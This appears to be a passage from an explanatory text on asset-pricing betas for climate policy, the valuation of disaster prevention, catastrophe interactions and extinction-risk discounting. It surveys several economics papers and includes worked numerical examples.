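The logarithm lowers the beta by up to about one, but doesn't make it negative. DICE already includes the logarithm, and its beta is still close to one. Additive damages lower every figure in the table by one, so growth uncertainty alone can give a negative beta if damages are proportional to warming. Lemoine recognises that his result depends on the damage function. If warming reduces the level of consumption rather than its growth rate, and each degree does more harm than the last, growth uncertainty can make growth insurance negative.

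The near-linear link between cumulative emissions and warming also counts against the objection. Each extra tonne in the air does trap less heat, as Lemoine says, but his model removes carbon from the air at a constant rate however much people have emitted. The oceans probably absorb carbon more slowly as the planet warms, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. This at least partly offsets the weaker heat-trapping, and helps to explain why total warming stays roughly proportional to total emissions. Zhou and van der Ploeg note that the IPCC has also used this proportional relationship. If it holds, an extra tonne causes about as much warming in a rich world as in a poor one, and the right-hand column is the better guide.

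### What if the economy and the climate are connected in other ways?

Dietz and colleagues drew growth and climate sensitivity independently, but *The risk-adjusted carbon price* (van den Bremer and van der Ploeg, 2021) derives an approximate formula for the optimal carbon price that allows shocks to the economy, temperature and damages to be correlated. If relative risk aversion is above one, the price is lower when good economic shocks tend to come with more warming, and higher when they tend to come with less. The price is also higher if damages tend to be worse when returns on assets are low.

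Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg's formula separates two attitudes that γ combines in Lemoine's model: aversion to risk and aversion to consumption that varies over time. Uncertainty about growth raises the carbon price only if the second is above one. Financial economists usually assume it is below one, in which case this uncertainty lowers the carbon price, just as it lowers share prices. So Lemoine's conclusion about growth uncertainty is less secure than his condition on risk aversion suggests. In van den Bremer and van der Ploeg's results, uncertainty about temperature and damages still raises the price. But their method relies on damages being a small share of output and leaves out tipping points and fat-tailed risks, so it is of little use for studying the catastrophes that interested Weitzman.

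Zhou and van der Ploeg found a way for the beta to be negative without any climate uncertainty at all. In their model, with its green and carbon-intensive sectors, it matters which sector has the good luck. An unexpected improvement in green technology makes people richer and also draws production away from the carbon-intensive sector. The world is then cooler, and an extra tonne does less harm. If damages rise with the square of warming and only green productivity is uncertain, the beta in the two-period version of the model is

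β = 1 + (1 − T₀/T₁)(1 − ⅔s)

Here T₀ is warming today, T₁ is expected warming later and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily green goods can replace carbon-intensive ones. The ⅔ is labour's share in production. If warming doubles, the beta is 1.17 for s = 1, 0.5 for s = 3 and −0.83 for s = 7. Zhou and van der Ploeg use 3 as their main value and cite other studies that use values from 2 to 26.

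Good luck in the carbon-intensive sector has the opposite effect, because it raises both income and emissions. If the sectors are the same size and have independent shocks of equal size, the two effects of substitution cancel, and the beta is 1.5 for any value of s. The beta can be negative only once the green sector is large enough to cause most of the uncertainty about consumption. Later, when carbon-intensive production has nearly disappeared, growth no longer affects the temperature. Damages are still a share of output, so the beta returns to one.

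A negative beta in this model is therefore temporary, and requires the fortunes of the two sectors to be fairly independent or opposed. In the simulations, the beta ranges from nearly −10 to 6 if good luck in one sector always comes with bad luck in the other, but stays fairly close to one if the sectors rise and fall together. Recessions and general-purpose technologies affect both sectors, so the most negative values are probably unrealistic.

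Even where the beta is negative, uncertainty raises the carbon price only modestly. With s = 3, it adds a little over 3% to the social cost of carbon at its peak around 2100, and with s = 7 it adds just over 8%. These figures include the effects of both precautionary saving and insurance. Zhou and van der Ploeg make productivity shocks independent over time, so the figures might be larger with shocks as persistent as those in GIVE.

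## Does the same reasoning hold for reducing the risk of a catastrophe?

The reasoning holds only in part. An extra dollar still does more good for poorer people, but the effect on the discount rate depends on what the money is used for. Spending can reduce the harm from a disaster (grain reserves), make a disaster less likely (laboratory safety rules), or prevent human extinction. The idea of insurance applies well to grain reserves but hardly at all to preventing extinction.

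### Softening a disaster or making it less likely

Suppose that in year 50 there is a 1% chance that consumption will be 40% lower than normal, and that γ is 3. An extra dollar is then worth 0.6^(−3) ≈ 4.63 times as much in the disaster as in normal times, and 1.036 times as much on average across the two outcomes. A project that pays out only in the disaster is therefore worth 4.63/1.036, or about 4.5 times as much as a safe project with the same expected payoff. Over 50 years, this is equivalent to using a discount rate 3 percentage points below the risk-free rate.

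Now suppose the project makes the disaster slightly less likely. In the futures it rescues, consumption rises all the way from 0.6 to 1, and each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. With u(c) = −1/(2c²), the gain in utility is

u(1) − u(0.6) = 0.889

This comes from 0.4 of extra consumption, so the average is 2.22 per unit. Dividing that by 1.036 gives a value about 2.1 times that of a safe payoff, which is equivalent to a discount rate 1.5 percentage points lower. Prevention is worth less than half as much as relief per expected dollar of benefit, although it may still be the better choice if it costs less.

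Both figures are calculated as if normal consumption were certain. If a disaster destroys 40% of whatever people would have had, preventing it saves twice as much in a world that is twice as rich. The benefit then has a growth component with a beta of one, and the CCAPM adds a premium to the discount rate for it. With independent yearly shocks of 4%, that premium is about 0.5 points, so the discount rate is still 1 point below the risk-free rate. But if average growth over the 50 years is uncertain by one percentage point, the premium is 1.5 points and cancels the insurance effect. A relief fund that pays a fixed sum avoids the premium, because its payout doesn't grow with the economy.

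### Why one beta is not enough

A project that pays nothing in normal times has no beta, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. For projects that do have a beta, we can test the usual formula by assuming that the benefit in the two-outcome example is c^β and ignoring ordinary growth uncertainty. A beta of one then adds 0.028 points to the discount rate, which is the risk premium in this example.

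| Beta | Exact change in the discount rate (points) | Change from multiplying beta by the premium (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| −1 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| −10 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| −20 | −3.0 | −0.6 |

The formula r_f + βπ is exact when growth is lognormal, but it badly understates the insurance value of a project that pays mainly in a rare disaster. The exact change in the discount rate levels off at 3 percentage points, because no project provides more insurance than one that pays only in the disaster, whereas the change given by the formula has no limit.

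The adjustment to the discount rate also depends on when the disaster might happen, so no single rate is right for all horizons. If a project is worth 4.5 times as much as a safe payoff, its discount rate should be 15 percentage points lower when the possible disaster is 10 years away, but only 0.75 points lower when it is 200 years away.

Weitzman (2012), in *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates*, proposed a declining rate for projects that still pay off in a catastrophe. He assumed that a share β of the expected payoff at each date has the same risk as the whole economy and that the rest is independent of it. The present value is then an average of two discount factors:

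e^(−r_t t) = (1 − β)e^(−r_f t) + βe^(−r_e t)

Here r_e is the average return on risky investments. With Weitzman's rates of 1% for r_f and 7% for r_e, and half the payoff in each category, the discount rate starts at 4%, falls to 2.3% after 50 years and 1.7% after 100, and approaches 1%. The present value of a payoff in 100 years is ten times what a constant 4% rate would give. But Weitzman's rate never drops below the risk-free rate, because the safe part of the payoff is no larger in a catastrophe than at other times. A project that pays more in a catastrophe should have a lower discount rate than Weitzman's.

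### How much should society spend on prevention?

Barro (2013), in *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters, and Discount Rates*, worked out the best level of spending on prevention. In his model, a government spends a share τ of GDP on environmental protection, which lowers the yearly probability of an environmental disaster from q(0) to q = q(0)e^(−λτ). A disaster permanently destroys a fraction b of output. If any spending is worthwhile, the best amount satisfies

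r_e − g = λq(1 − τ) × [E(1 − b)^(1−γ) − 1] / (γ − 1)

where r_e is now the expected return on a claim to the economy's output and g is its expected growth. The last factor is the utility difference from the two-outcome example, and equals 0.889 again if b is 40% and γ is 3.

The left-hand side is the discount rate for a risky asset, minus growth. Preventing a disaster preserves a share of all future output, so its benefits have the same risk as output. The insurance value appears on the right-hand side, in the size of the benefit, so someone who looked only at the discount rate could mistake prevention for an ordinary risky investment.

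Barro used 185 episodes since 1870 in which a country's GDP per person fell by at least 10% to estimate a disaster probability of 4% a year and an average loss of 21%. He assumed that environmental disasters account for 1 percentage point of the 4% and set γ at 3.3. Spending is then worthwhile only if λ is above 8.63. At λ = 10, spending 1% of GDP cuts the yearly probability of an environmental disaster from 1% to about 0.9%. The best level of spending is 1.4% of GDP at λ = 10 and 4.2% at λ = 20.

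Raising γ to 5 increases the required return, but it also increases the best level of spending at λ = 20 from 4.2% to 7.2% of GDP. Greater risk aversion increases the welfare loss from disasters, and this outweighs the effect of the higher discount rate. So a high discount rate is not in itself a reason to spend less on prevention.

The amounts are much less certain. None of the 185 disasters was environmental, so the 1% is an assumption, and halving it lowers the best level of spending to 0.7% of GDP when λ = 20. Barro also says he can't judge whether λ = 10 is about right, far too high or far too low. Uncertainty about how well prevention works therefore matters at least as much as the choice of discount rate.

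### What if there are several catastrophes?

The CCAPM applies to projects that are too small to change total consumption. Averting a global catastrophe could change it a great deal, so *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) argues that society can't evaluate such projects one at a time.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless someone averts them. Each would halve consumption, and γ is 2. If there were only one, society would give up 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. If the other were still going to happen, society would give up 40%, because people would be poorer and would value extra consumption more. To avert both, it would give up 60%, less than the 80% found by adding 40% for each.

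If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society does best by averting only one. The first project leaves people with less to spend, and the second is then worth only 33% of what remains. The same problem arises with many small catastrophes. If averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only about 17 of them when γ is 2, and about six when γ is 4.

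Barro gets the opposite result for background risk. Raising the probability of other disasters from 3% to 4% a year lowers the best level of environmental spending from 4.2% to 3.9% of GDP at λ = 20. The results differ because, as with the carbon price, the effect depends on aversion to consumption that varies over time as well as aversion to risk. In Martin and Pindyck's model, aversion to variation over time equals γ and is above one, whereas Barro sets it separately at 0.5.

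### Tipping points and geoengineering

With a climate tipping point, the economy is growing and people can influence the hazard. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015) added random productivity growth and an irreversible tipping point to the DICE model. Warming makes the tipping point more likely, so cutting emissions lowers the hazard.

Growth risk alone raises their estimate of the social cost of carbon in 2005 by 65%, to $61 per ton of carbon. Adding the tipping point raises it to $125, or to $354 under some plausible assumptions about tipping. These estimates don't require a global collapse, only bad and lasting damage. In their main cases, the figure with both risks lies between the figures for each risk alone. Growth risk therefore lowers the social cost of carbon when the model includes the tipping point, although it raises it otherwise.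 As with Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes, adding separate estimates would give the wrong total.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, study a different hazard, the sudden end of solar geoengineering. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight but would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so temperatures would jump if it stopped suddenly. They assume a 0.5% chance of a sudden stop in each year that geoengineering is running, and a permanent loss that is larger the more warming it had been offsetting.

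To price the shares of energy companies, they multiply the hazard by the rise in the value of a dollar when it strikes:

adjusted hazard = hazard × (consumption after / consumption before)^(−γ)

With their γ of 8, a 12.5% loss multiplies the hazard by 2.9, so investors price the 0.5% chance as if it were about 1.5%. The 2.9 is the weight on a dollar that arrives after the disaster, like the 4.63 in the two-outcome example. The dollars saved by preventing the 12.5% loss have an average weight of only about 1.8. Hartzmark and Shue therefore calculate the best carbon tax from the change in total welfare rather than from the adjusted hazard.

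Their results also illustrate why a constant beta can fail. If geoengineering stops soon after it begins, green energy companies gain value, so their shares are a hedge. If it stops once carbon dioxide has passed about 650 parts per million (it is 427 today), the economy suffers so much damage that these companies lose value too, and their shares add to investors' risk.

### Preventing extinction

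Treating extinction as a disaster that reduces consumption to almost nothing is a mistake, because extinction leaves no survivors who need another dollar. In a disaster that does leave survivors, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. With γ = 3, a 99% loss makes a dollar a million times more valuable. Weitzman shows that if growth follows a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme outcomes more weight than a normal distribution does, the risk-free rate falls to minus infinity and the risk premium rises to infinity. This is the mathematics behind his "dismal theorem".

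A better starting point is the value of being alive. The derivation below is original to this text, although each step is standard. Let u(c) be the utility of a year of life with consumption c, and let the utility of not being alive be zero. A common choice is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where the constant ū is large enough to make life worth living. Dividing by the value of an extra unit of consumption gives the value of a year of life in consumption units, v(c) = u(c)/u′(c). The beta of a project that makes survival slightly more likely is the elasticity of v:

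β = −c u″(c)/u′(c) + c u′(c)/u(c) = γ + c/v

Both terms are positive, so the beta is greater than γ. If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth four times annual consumption, the beta is 2.25.

The benefit of preventing extinction exists only in worlds that survive, and a year of life is worth more consumption in a rich world than in a poor one. This suggests a positive beta. People often call efforts to prevent extinction insurance, which would suggest a negative beta, but insurance pays out in the bad outcome, and after extinction nobody would be left to receive the payment.

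A beta of 2.25 implies a high discount rate, but the benefit grows with consumption too. Multiplying v(c) by u′(c) gives u(c) again, so the value today of surviving in year t is

E[e^(−δt) u(c_t)] / u′(c_0)

This is the expected utility of surviving, converted into today's consumption. In the example, a year's utility is 4 at today's consumption, 4.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 5, so growth and uncertainty about growth make little difference. With 2% growth and 4% volatility, the discount rate for a beta of 2 is 4.3%. Discounting at that rate alone would cut a benefit due in 100 years to one seventy-fifth of its value. But the benefit also grows, and with no time preference it is worth slightly more than if it came today.

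Data on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a lower but still positive beta. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, a meta-analysis of surveys, puts the income elasticity of this willingness to pay at about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. If 0.55 also applied to extinction and γ were 2, the value of surviving would fall by about 2.7% a year under the same growth assumptions, and a benefit due in 100 years would be worth a fifteenth of the same benefit today. But these surveys compare people who face small personal risks, so they may be weak evidence of how much a far richer society would value its own survival.

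### Does a higher risk of extinction make prevention less worthwhile?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that it does. If humanity has a constant chance M of dying out each year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − M)^t, so extinction risk acts like a discount rate. Individual deaths don't have this effect on people who care about their descendants, because births can replace the dead. With a constant population and no other reason for impatience, a family line's discount rate is M. A higher extinction risk therefore makes people less patient, which Growiec and Prettner say weakens the incentive to prevent extinction.

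The answer depends on how much of the risk a project removes. Suppose utility is constant and people discount it at 1% a year for other reasons. A permanent cut of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly risk is worth about 9.1 years of utility if the risk starts at 0.1%, but only 2.6 if it starts at 1%. The paradox is that the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing the whole risk, however, is worth more when the risk is higher, with a value of 9.1 years if it starts at 0.1% and 50 if it starts at 1%. The argument applies best to a project that deals with one threat and leaves large ones in place.

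A background risk of extinction thus has the opposite effect to the background catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck consider. Extinction leaves no one to benefit, whereas those catastrophes leave survivors who value help more because they are poorer.

In later work on AI, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to build AI that could replace all human labour. They say these conclusions can change only if utility is unbounded, because enough wealth could then compensate for a serious risk of extinction. In the example above, utility can rise only from 4 to 5, so even limitless wealth would justify at most a 20% chance of immediate extinction.

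### Has anyone applied a beta to extinction or AI risk?

Almost no published work seems to do this explicitly. The closest is *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which prices AI shares rather than efforts to make AI safer. AI agents wrote most of the paper to a human economist's specification, and Chen writes in the preface that one proposition, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written.

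In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. AI stocks rise in value when this happens, so households buy them as a hedge. The risk of extinction makes the hedge less valuable, because stocks pay nothing after extinction.

The example also shows that beta can depend on whose consumption is used to measure it. With Chen's figures, the leap multiplies dividends on AI shares by 3.2. This implies a beta of about 2.9 against total consumption, which would make the shares risky, but about −4 against the typical household's consumption, which makes them insurance. The climate beta uses total consumption, so it would have the wrong sign for most people if a catastrophe or a boom made them poorer while total consumption rose.
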